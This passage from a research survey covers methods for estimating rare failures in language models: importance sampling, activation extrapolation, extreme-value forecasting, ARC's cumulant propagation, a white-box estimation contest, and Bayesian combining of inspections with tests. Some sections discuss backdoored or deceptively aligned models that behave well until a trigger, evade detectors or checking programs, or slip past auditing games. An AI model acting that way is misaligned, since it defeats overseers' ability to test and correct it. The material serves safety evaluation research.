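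The models were transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters and random Spanish tokens. They drew the token at each position independently, so the probability of an input is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

To estimate the true probabilities, they ran the models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution and counted how often each token came out. They then tested the methods on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The counts give imprecise estimates for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative standard error of about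 48%.

Each method could run the model 2^16 (65,536) times. In that many ordinary tests, a one-in-100,000 token has about an even chance of appearing, and a one-in-a-billion token has about one chance in 15,000. If the token never appeared, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its probability at about one in 22,000, which is higher than any of the true probabilities.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss:

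p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Here p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss.

Before scoring each method, they replaced every estimate x with a × x^c + b. A positive b turns an estimate of zero into a small positive number, which keeps the loss finite. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on tokens other than the one they were scoring. This requires the true probabilities of those other tokens, which an auditor of a real model would not have.

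### Searching for inputs and reweighting them

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution in which the target appears more often, then correct for the change by giving each input a weight:

weight = probability under the original distribution / probability under the new one

The estimate is the total weight of the inputs that produce the target, divided by the number of samples. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sampled inputs produce the target, and each is 10 million times as likely under the new distribution as under the original. Each has a weight of 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁸. Ordinary testing would take about 100 million samples to produce one such output.

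The simpler method, independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), adjusts each position in the input separately. It uses gradients to approximate how much each possible token at a position would raise the target's score. It then multiplies each token's original probability by e^(s/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here s is the approximate increase in score, and T controls how strongly the method favours tokens that raise the score.

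This works less well when the target depends on a combination of tokens. Suppose the target appears only if the input starts with a bracket and ends with a digit, or the other way round. Making brackets and digits more likely at both ends also produces many inputs with two brackets or two digits, which don't produce the target.

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) can handle such combinations because it starts from a complete input and changes one token at a time. It uses gradients to propose changes that are likely to raise the target's score. It then accepts or rejects each change by a random rule, so that in the long run inputs appear in proportion to their original probability times e^(target's score/T). The constant that turns these proportions into probabilities is unknown, so MHIS estimates it from the same samples.

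### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, none of which has to produce the target. They then fit a simple distribution to the model's activations and calculate how much of that distribution lies where the model would produce the target.

Gaussian logit difference (GLD) is the most direct version. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token. For each input, GLD measures how far the target token's logit is below the highest one, then fits a normal distribution to these gaps. If the average gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap falls 6 standard deviations below its average, to zero. Under the fitted distribution, the probability of this is about one in a billion.

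The estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve. If the standard deviation were 2.4 instead of 2, the target would be only 5 standard deviations from the average, and the estimate would be about 290 times as high. Nearly all the samples are close to the average, so they provide little evidence about the shape of the curve that far out.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) makes more use of the activations. It takes the 512 activations just before the model computes its logits and transforms them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then splits each sample into two parts, one measuring how far the activations extend in a direction that favours the target and the other containing everything else. QLD combines the first part of every sample with the second part of every other, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations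 that would produce the target.

If each part is favourable in one sample in 10,000, the estimate could be one in 100 million even if both parts were never favourable in the same sample. This assumes that the parts are independent, as in the example of the bank's two signals, and the assumption can fail in the same way. Removing the correlation between two quantities doesn't make them independent. For instance, if x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, but x determines x².

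### Which methods did better

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Of the importance sampling methods, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. This was a negative result for ARC, because extrapolation is much closer to the heuristic estimates ARC hopes to use on large networks.

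Parulekar and Liu later found the opposite ranking on the same benchmark. They scored the estimates without adjusting them first, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole reversal.

They added their own method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations, keeps the 40% closest to producing the target, and copies these to get back to 2,000. It then changes the copies at random, without letting any end up further from the target than the 40% cutoff. It repeats this until the activations produce the target, then estimates the event's probability by multiplying the shares that survived each round. A one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4^23 is a little under one in a billion.

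The table shows the average loss across the eight input distributions, using a version of the loss that penalises overestimates and underestimates about equally. Lower is better. An estimate wrong by a factor of 100 scores about 16, and one wrong by a factor of 1,000 scores about 59.

| Layers in the model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | Parulekar and Liu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
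| 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |

The importance samplers score badly because they often found no input that produced the target and returned zero. The penalty for a zero depends on a constant that Parulekar and Liu had to choose. With theirs, the penalty is about 30 for a one-in-a-billion token and about 3,400 for a one-in-100,000 token. A larger constant makes the importance samplers look better. The table is therefore good evidence that these methods often fail completely, but weaker evidence of how far behind they are.

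QLD almost never returns zero, but it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. An auditor worried about catastrophes might prefer overestimates. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates more heavily, QLD had the lowest average loss on all three models. On the one-layer model, its loss was 8, compared with 670 for their own method.

The paper's own method takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. Without the tokens whose reference values were least reliable, it no longer consistently beat QLD on the more even-handed loss. Its estimates also depend on the distribution fitted to the activations. In a small check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 11 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low with a normal distribution, and none were that low with a distribution that has more extreme values. Because the method changes activations directly, it may also count some that no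 real input could cause.

### Forecasting from sampled outputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a model's outputs instead of its activations, which lets them study much larger models. They call the probability that a query leads to a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. A query that gets a safe answer on one attempt might still get a dangerous one if it is tried a thousand times. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the researchers forecast how high those probabilities will be among many more queries than they tested.

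Their forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

−ln(−ln p)

They assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard patterns for extreme values. If so, the top score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

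For example, suppose the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁸ for the top query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the top query in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On the straight line, it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 10⁻⁴·⁵ for the top query in 10,000 and 10⁻³·⁴ for the top query in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on queries that another model had written to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on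 average.

Fitting a distribution to all the scores instead of the top ten gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The gap was wider for forecasts of how often a query's elicitation probability would exceed a threshold. With 1,000 test queries, the average error in these forecasts was 0.76 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel method and 4.04 for the fit to all scores.

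The method doesn't need weights or activations. For most tests, the researchers needed only the probability the model assigns to one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run per query. Because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, they also sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, which takes much more compute. The average error in forecasting the worst query in this test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although the test was smaller and covered fewer substances.

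Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, and they assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Their forecasts also depend on the straight line continuing beyond the data, which it might not if the model has a backdoor with a secret password.

### Rare replies from larger models

Importance sampling can also be used on larger models when the input is fixed and the randomness comes from the model's choice of words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed that checking one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama 3.1 8B replied harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token, but 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

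Another model judged which replies were harmful, and it may have flagged some harmless ones by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to get a harmful reply even if the model being tested never gave one. Errors in recognising a very rare behaviour limit the accuracy of any estimate of how often it occurs.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples, Angell and colleagues steer the model away from refusing, so that it produces harmful replies more often. They then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. They also blend the two models, or let the steered model write only the opening, to keep the replies close to those the original would give. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability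 of about one in 10,000.

This is a practical use of white-box access, but it has been checked only for probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor predictor of the probability for another.

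Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid creating an unsafe model. They generate many replies at once, pause at intervals, and use the model's activations to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to lead to the behaviour. They copy replies in the more likely groups and drop some in the others, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

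Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies with a weight of 0.01 each, and two look promising. The method might continue 50 copies of these two in total, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of these copies end in the behaviour and no other reply does, the estimate is 0.002. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the method groups the replies, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

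A perfect guide would be the probability that an unfinished reply will end in the behaviour. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that before the first token, this probability is exactly the number the researchers want to estimate, so any practical method must use a rougher guide. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a random walk, similar to MHIS, through complete replies.

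### When nobody can find a failing input

All of these sampling methods add up the weights of the failures they find, so if they find none, the estimate is zero. A method can be right on average and still return zero nearly every time if it very occasionally returns a large number.

Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input produces one particular string. Nobody knows how to find such an input, so a search would almost certainly find no failures and suggest a failure rate of zero. But the function's outputs look random, so we can sensibly estimate the rate as one in 2^256 without finding a failure.

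In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave an example closer to ARC's main worry. A deceptively aligned model might behave well until it detects that the year is 2032. To find the bad behavior by search, an evaluator would have to write an input that convinces the model that the year is 2032. An estimate based on the internals could in principle account for the part of the model that checks the date, even if nobody could write such an input.

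This is why Wu and Hilton still value extrapolation despite its poor scores. They also want to use the estimates in training. Developers already use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make a model fail and train it to handle them, but they have nothing to train on if the search finds no failures. An extrapolated estimate is positive even without a known failure, so developers can train the model to reduce it. In the GLD example, training that moved the target from 12 points behind to 14 would lower the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 800 billion.

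That would help only if the estimate tracked the true probability during training. A model could learn to make its activations look well behaved on ordinary inputs without removing the rare failure, just as a model can learn to pass a detector. Any efficient estimator would also miss provably undetectable backdoors, because if its estimates reliably differed between the backdoored model and the clean one, they could be used to detect the backdoor.

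The existing extrapolation methods are far from this goal. QLD and GLD fit a distribution to the last step of the computation and do not model how the earlier layers produced it. No one has shown that they work on natural prompts, where each word depends on the others, or on failures that develop over a long reply. ARC has since made more progress on networks with random weights, where researchers can work out the distribution of activations layer by layer and estimate some rare events more accurately than sampling does.

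## Predicting average outputs without running the network

ARC's early extrapolation methods examined only the last step of a network's computation. Its current programme aims to follow the whole computation, from the distribution of inputs to the distribution of outputs, without running the network on any input. ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random testing can with the same amount of computation.

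If a checking program gives 1 to catastrophic outputs and 0 to all others, its average output is the failure rate, meaning the probability of a catastrophe. ARC wants to use this rate in adversarial training, which would need an estimate of it at every step. Sampling is too slow to provide these estimates if failures are very rare.

ARC's example is a checking program that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true. Each condition is true for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

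10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one catastrophe. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. The estimate would be rough because each condition would appear only about once, but even 100 million samples per condition would be a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

As with the bank's two signals, the reduction in testing depends entirely on independence. Three million tests would probably miss a dependence that raised the true rate to one in a billion, even though that is a billion times the estimate. The evaluator therefore has to use the structure of the model, the checking program and the input distribution to establish independence.

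ARC imagines that an algorithm, rather than a person reading the network, would estimate the average output from an explanation written in a formal language. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as hard to read. ARC wants it to capture a full understanding of the network, while most interpretability research seeks a partial understanding that people can follow.

### Deduction instead of induction

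ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows by deduction from the network's structure. The term has no formal definition, but an example shows how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose a network takes inputs of n bits, and a simple calculation from its weights suggests that its average output is 0. An estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time.

A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, because it assumes that the 100 inputs are representative. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, or about 10⁻²⁸ when n = 100. It counts the 100 results and keeps the original estimate of 0 for every other input, because nothing in the known structure connects the inputs it checked to the ones it didn't.

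ARC believes that if a network always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, much as in its no-coincidence conjecture. The estimator should change its answer only when it receives that explanation, not when it sees 100 outputs of 1, even though those results would be extremely unlikely if the output were usually 0. This strictness makes sense for a model that behaves well on every test and badly elsewhere, because the tests don't represent how that model behaves in general.

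### The presumption of independence

A mechanistic estimator needs a starting assumption when it has no explanation. ARC assumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a reason they are not.

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. All three bits must then be 1, which happens for one input in eight if each bit is independently 1 half the time. Each pair is 1 a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the pairs as independent would answer one in 16. Given an explanation that both pairs contain x₂, the estimator would correct its answer.

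Christiano, Neyman and Xu asked in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) whether there is a general framework for estimates of this kind. They called such estimates "heuristic", but ARC now calls them "mechanistic". Their paper also introduced cumulant propagation for circuits made of additions and multiplications. ARC's main results so far use this method.

### The matching sampling principle

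ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as random sampling in the same time, provided the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation's length can be at most a constant multiple of the number of weights.

To state the conditions precisely, let M be the network and ε the error the evaluator will tolerate. Averaging M's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator has to meet the same standard:

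- Its running time is at most a constant times (1/ε²) × (the time to run M once).
- Its squared error is at most ε² × (the variance of M's output).
- It is mechanistic.

For ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its error must be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

ARC argues that it should be possible to predict a network's average output without running it. The argument starts with a circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, an estimator can use an explanation of this to correct its estimate without running the circuit.

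Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first ten bits, and the circuit might happen to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, for no deeper reason. Once the explanation identifies those ten bits, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact average. If it only has time for 512, it can test those and count half of the rest as 1s. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

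This gain is modest, so ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling in general. It expects them to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit. The conjecture is still bold, because it implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

The principle as stated so far has a loophole. The explanation could simply contain the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. This would meet every condition on time and error, but the explanation would reveal nothing about the network's structure.

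ARC closes the loophole by splitting the input into a context, c, and a remainder, x. The estimator has to give the average output over x for a context chosen at random, and ARC averages both sides of the error condition over contexts:

average over c of (estimate − true average for c)² ≤ ε² × average over c of (variance of the output for c)

If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ contexts, each with its own average. An explanation about as long as the network cannot list all these averages, so it has to describe something that helps predict most of them. ARC does not require accuracy on every context, because a context could encode a difficult program that no explanation written in advance would cover.

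The principle is only that a good explanation exists. In a more practical version, a second algorithm tracks the training and builds the explanation alongside the network, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If building the explanation took as long as training the network, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

In both versions, the estimator uses the explanation without checking that it is true. A developer who built the explanation during its own training run could accept that, but an outside evaluator would have to trust whoever supplied the explanation. ARC has considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify. That would mean allowing the running time to increase by a factor equal to the number of weights, which ARC does not expect to be feasible.

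### How cumulant propagation works

ARC began with networks whose weights are random, because every network starts that way before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate weighted sums with a nonlinear step such as a ReLU. Every layer has the same number of neurons, n, called the width. The inputs are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

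Cumulant propagation passes a summary of the whole input distribution through such a network, one layer at a time, instead of sampling individual inputs. The summary consists of statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. For a single quantity, the third cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

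A network with two inputs is enough to show the steps. Its first layer computes

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

The second layer has one neuron, which receives y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) and outputs ReLU(y). The aim is to find the average of ReLU(y).

1. A weighted sum of independent normal inputs is also normal, so the distributions of z₁ and z₂ are known exactly. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
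2. A normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ, after a ReLU. Here σ is 1, so both neurons average 0.399. Similar exact formulas give each a variance of 0.341 and the pair a covariance of 0.180.
3. The mean of y is 0.399 − 0.399 = 0. Its variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.180 = 0.322, so its standard deviation is 0.568.
4. If y were normal, the average of ReLU(y) would be 0.399 × 0.568 = 0.227.

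The true average is 0.178. The estimate is too high because y is not normally distributed. For about 35% of inputs, both first-layer neurons are off and y is exactly 0, whereas a normally distributed variable has zero probability of taking any single exact value. Tracking more cumulants corrects part of the error.

| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated average of ReLU(y) |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.329 |
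| Also the covariance of the first-layer neurons | 0.227 |
| Also the fourth cumulant of y | 0.206 |
| True average | 0.178 |

The third cumulant doesn't help here because y is symmetric around 0. In a wide network, each neuron sums hundreds of weakly related quantities. Such sums are close to normal, so the approximation in the fourth step is much better, and it improves as the network gets wider.

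The general algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. Weighted sums introduce no new error. At each nonlinear step, the algorithm approximates the function with polynomials fitted to the current mean and variance, and drops the terms that matter least. A higher K gives more accurate estimates in wide networks, but the number of cumulants grows quickly. For a layer of 256 neurons, the covariance table has 65,536 entries and the third-order table has 16.8 million. From the third order upwards, Wu and colleagues store the largest table in a compressed form that cuts running time by a factor of about n.

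The researchers also had to treat cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once separately, because these do not shrink as the network gets wider. Two different neurons in a wide network are only weakly correlated, so dropping small terms that involve them adds little error. When the researchers removed the separate treatment of repeated neurons, the error stopped falling with width, and the method no longer matched sampling.

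### Results on random networks

Sending one input through a layer of width n takes about n² multiplications, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers, small enough ε, and polynomial activation functions, and they believe it extends to ReLUs.

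The case K = 2 illustrates where the saving comes from. Updating a table of covariances at one layer requires multiplying n × n tables, which is about as much work as running a few multiples of n inputs through that layer. Tracking covariances gives a squared error of about 1/n², compared with about 1/n from n samples. Sampling would need about n² inputs to reach the same error.

The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so Wu and colleagues also tested their algorithms on ReLU networks. They compared each estimate with an average over 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples. On networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold.

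They also estimated the probability of rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a step that outputs 1 if a neuron's value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples, their method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. With that many samples, sampling would find no such event about 99 times in 100. The method was more accurate than every alternative they tried down to probabilities of roughly one in 57 million.

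This goes well beyond the earlier extrapolation methods, but a neuron with an unusually high value is a simple kind of rare event. The test does not show that the method could find a hidden trigger trained into the weights.

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so developers can also train a network by optimizing them. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, without running either on sampled inputs. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The researchers hope it will help more with very rare and very harmful events, which ordinary training might never encounter.

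### From random weights to real models

The guarantee bounds the average error over networks with random weights, not the error for any particular network. For example, if the average squared error is 10⁻⁶, at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error above 10⁻⁴. The estimate could still be badly wrong for some of those networks, and the theorem does not identify them.

Even the 1% doesn't apply to a trained network, because training selects the weights for what they do. ARC's summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, explains that particular high-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, so an algorithm that tracks only the low orders could miss them. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much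 harder. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, for networks with two layers of weights in which only the second was trained.

Depth is a problem even in untrained networks because errors build up from layer to layer. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. The theorem guarantees that this would reverse in a wide enough network, but it does not specify the width needed. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

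The savings are also counted in arithmetic operations, not running time, and ARC acknowledges that its programs often take longer to run than sampling. It had not seriously tried to optimise them, so this may be easier to fix than the problem of depth. Language models present a further difficulty because cumulant propagation starts from an input distribution with a known formula, while a language model's input distribution is a vast collection of text. Extending the method to inputs available only as samples is an open problem.

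### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these methods. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and a fixed allowance of arithmetic, and estimates the average output of each neuron. The score is the squared error in the final layer multiplied by the share of the allowance used. This share has a minimum value, so that inaccurate programs cannot win by doing very little arithmetic. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

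In the first full phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that phase had 32 layers and a width of 256.

These methods were much better than drawing inputs at random. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes an entry that uses the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network without added constants doubles its output. The average output over normally distributed inputs is therefore the average over all directions times a known number, so only the directions need sampling. For a network with 256 inputs, that number is about 15.98.

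The entry uses 66,048 directions, arranged so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree five. It relies on white-box access because it uses the weights to correct the first two layers and to skip neurons that rarely switch on, but it isn't mechanistic in ARC's sense. On 100 new networks, its author measured a mean squared error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ using 41% of the allowance. For cumulant propagation, the author reports an error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 28 times as high, at three times the full allowance.

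skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used a similar arrangement of directions and reported a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Both results come from the entrants themselves.

In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the participant jamesrahenry (2026) used a language model to help compare the published entries. One team cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 77%, but structured sampling was still about eight times more accurate. The team had more success combining the approaches by using a mechanistic estimate of the ninth layer to correct a sampled estimate of the last layer, which lowered the error by about 18%.

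This survey may not represent the strongest entries. The method behind the top public score was unpublished, and *A technique census of Phase 1*, the original forum post, calls the published work a heavily selected sample. It cites one entrant who found 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

The networks' width and depth also mattered. In a separate test, jamesrahenry found that an analytic method and ordinary sampling were about equally accurate at a width of 256 and a depth of 32. At a width of 1,024, the analytic method stayed ahead to a depth of at least 48. The first phase therefore used networks near the point where ARC's approach loses its advantage over ordinary sampling, and the structured methods were better than ordinary sampling.

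For the second phase, AIcrowd changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and 16 layers, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), which describes one entry, reports results suggesting that the change helped these methods. On 100 public networks, tracking means and covariances used about 2% of the allowance. An improved form of random sampling used about 7% and still had 2.65 times the squared error.

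The entry takes 75% of its answer from the covariance method and 25% from sampling. If the errors of the two methods were unrelated, the squared error of the mixture would be

0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 2.65 ≈ 0.73

relative to the covariance method alone. The measured figure was 0.75, because the errors were slightly correlated. A less accurate method can thus improve a better one if it makes different mistakes.

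The second phase accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, and a participant on the contest forum says the winners will be announced on 15 November. It is not yet known whether the winners will have used mechanistic methods or better sampling. The public scores are provisional because AIcrowd will rank the final entries on networks that nobody has seen. ARC awards separate prizes for ideas, but its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, so only the prizes for the best score will show which approach is more accurate.

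### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Even a perfect method of estimating the failure rate would rely on a program to recognise failures correctly. If a model is more capable than that program, training it to lower the estimated failure rate might teach it to produce catastrophic outputs that the program classifies as safe.

ARC hopes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, a method for checking whether a normal-looking result has its normal cause. The standard analogy is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. The camera image usually shows the diamond because it is there. If a thief replaced the diamond with a photograph, the image would look the same for a different reason.

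For an AI system, the first step would be to explain why the checking program reports no catastrophe on training inputs. A detector would then flag any new input for which the program reports no catastrophe, but for an unusual reason. Developers would train the model to make both reported catastrophes and flagged inputs rare. This requires a checking program robust enough that a model can fool it only by deliberately working out how, because the detector would look for traces of that extra reasoning.

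The 2025 post outlines this plan in a footnote, with a caveat that many details are missing. The plan needs an explanation of a trained model's behaviour, but ARC's published algorithm works only for random networks. The detector would also need to distinguish deception from harmless novelty, because an ordinary input of an unfamiliar kind could also pass the checking program for an unusual reason.

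## Combining a clean inspection with clean tests

An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release often knows only that an inspection of its internals found no defects and that it passed all its tests. A proof or a reliable estimate of its failure rate is rarely available. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can combine the inspection and test results into one estimate.

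### Updating on each result

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of defect, such as a backdoor. An inspection catches 80% of such defects and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. Among 10,000 models like this one, 1,000 have the defect, and the inspection clears 200 of them. It also clears 8,550 of the 9,000 sound models. The chance that a cleared model has the defect is therefore 200/8,750, or about 2.3%.

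The model then passes 3,000 random tests. If the defect would show in one test in 1,000, a defective model has only about a 5% chance of passing them all. About 10 of the 200 wrongly cleared models would pass, so the chance of a defect falls from about 2.3% to about 0.12%. But if the defect would show in one test in a million, more than 199 of the 200 would pass, so the chance stays at about 2.3% and nearly all the reassurance comes from the inspection.

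The contribution of each result is easier to see in odds, meaning the probability that the model is defective divided by the probability that it is sound:

odds after = odds before × (miss rate / share of sound models cleared) × (1 − q)^n

Here q is how often the defect would show in tests, and n is the number of clean tests. In the example, the inspection divides the odds by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. The tests divide the odds by about 20 if q is one in 1,000, but only by 1.003 if q is one in a million. At the lower rate, it would take about 1.6 million clean tests to reduce the odds as much as the inspection does.

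The evaluator estimates the chance of a failure by multiplying the chance that the defect is present by how often it would cause a failure. If q is one in 1,000 in real use as well as in tests, the chance of a failure on the next request is 0.12% × 1/1,000, or about one in 860,000. This estimate covers only one kind of defect, so the evaluator has to add the risk from every other kind.

### If the catch rate is wrong

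Evaluators usually measure catch rates on planted defects. If the inspection catches only 20% of natural defects, a clean result lowers the chance of a defect from 10% to 8.6%, rather than 2.3%. Tests can make up for much of this if the defect shows often. For a defect that shows once in 1,000 tests, 3,000 clean tests would still lower the chance to about 0.5%, but for one that shows once in a million, the chance would remain about 8.5%.

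*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) warns against concluding that a model lacks a feature just because nobody has found it. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, raised a similar concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It argued that the auditing games Anthropic cited were not clearly representative of the actual assessment and had failed to catch a deliberately misaligned model of similar ability.

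False-alarm rates can also differ between sets of models. The backdoor detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run.

If the false-alarm rate in the worked example were one in three, the chance of a defect after a clean inspection would rise only from 2.3% to 3.2%. The chance of a defect after an alarm would change much more, falling from 64% to 21%.

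### If the inspection and the tests miss the same defects

The calculation assumes that a defect the inspection misses is as likely as any other to show up in tests. Suppose instead that 80% of defects are crude and would show up in one test in 1,000, while 20% are subtle and would show up in one test in a million. The inspection catches every crude defect and misses every subtle one. The catch rate is still 80%, but any defect that remains must be subtle. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of a defect is still about 2.3%, roughly 20 times what the evaluator calculated.

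The inspection and the tests can easily miss the same defect if the inspection only reads activations on the test prompts, since both may miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in those prompts. A scan of the weights complements testing better. Redwood describes another possible common cause of failure: if Mythos Preview were misaligned, its assessments would probably be less reliable than other evidence suggests.

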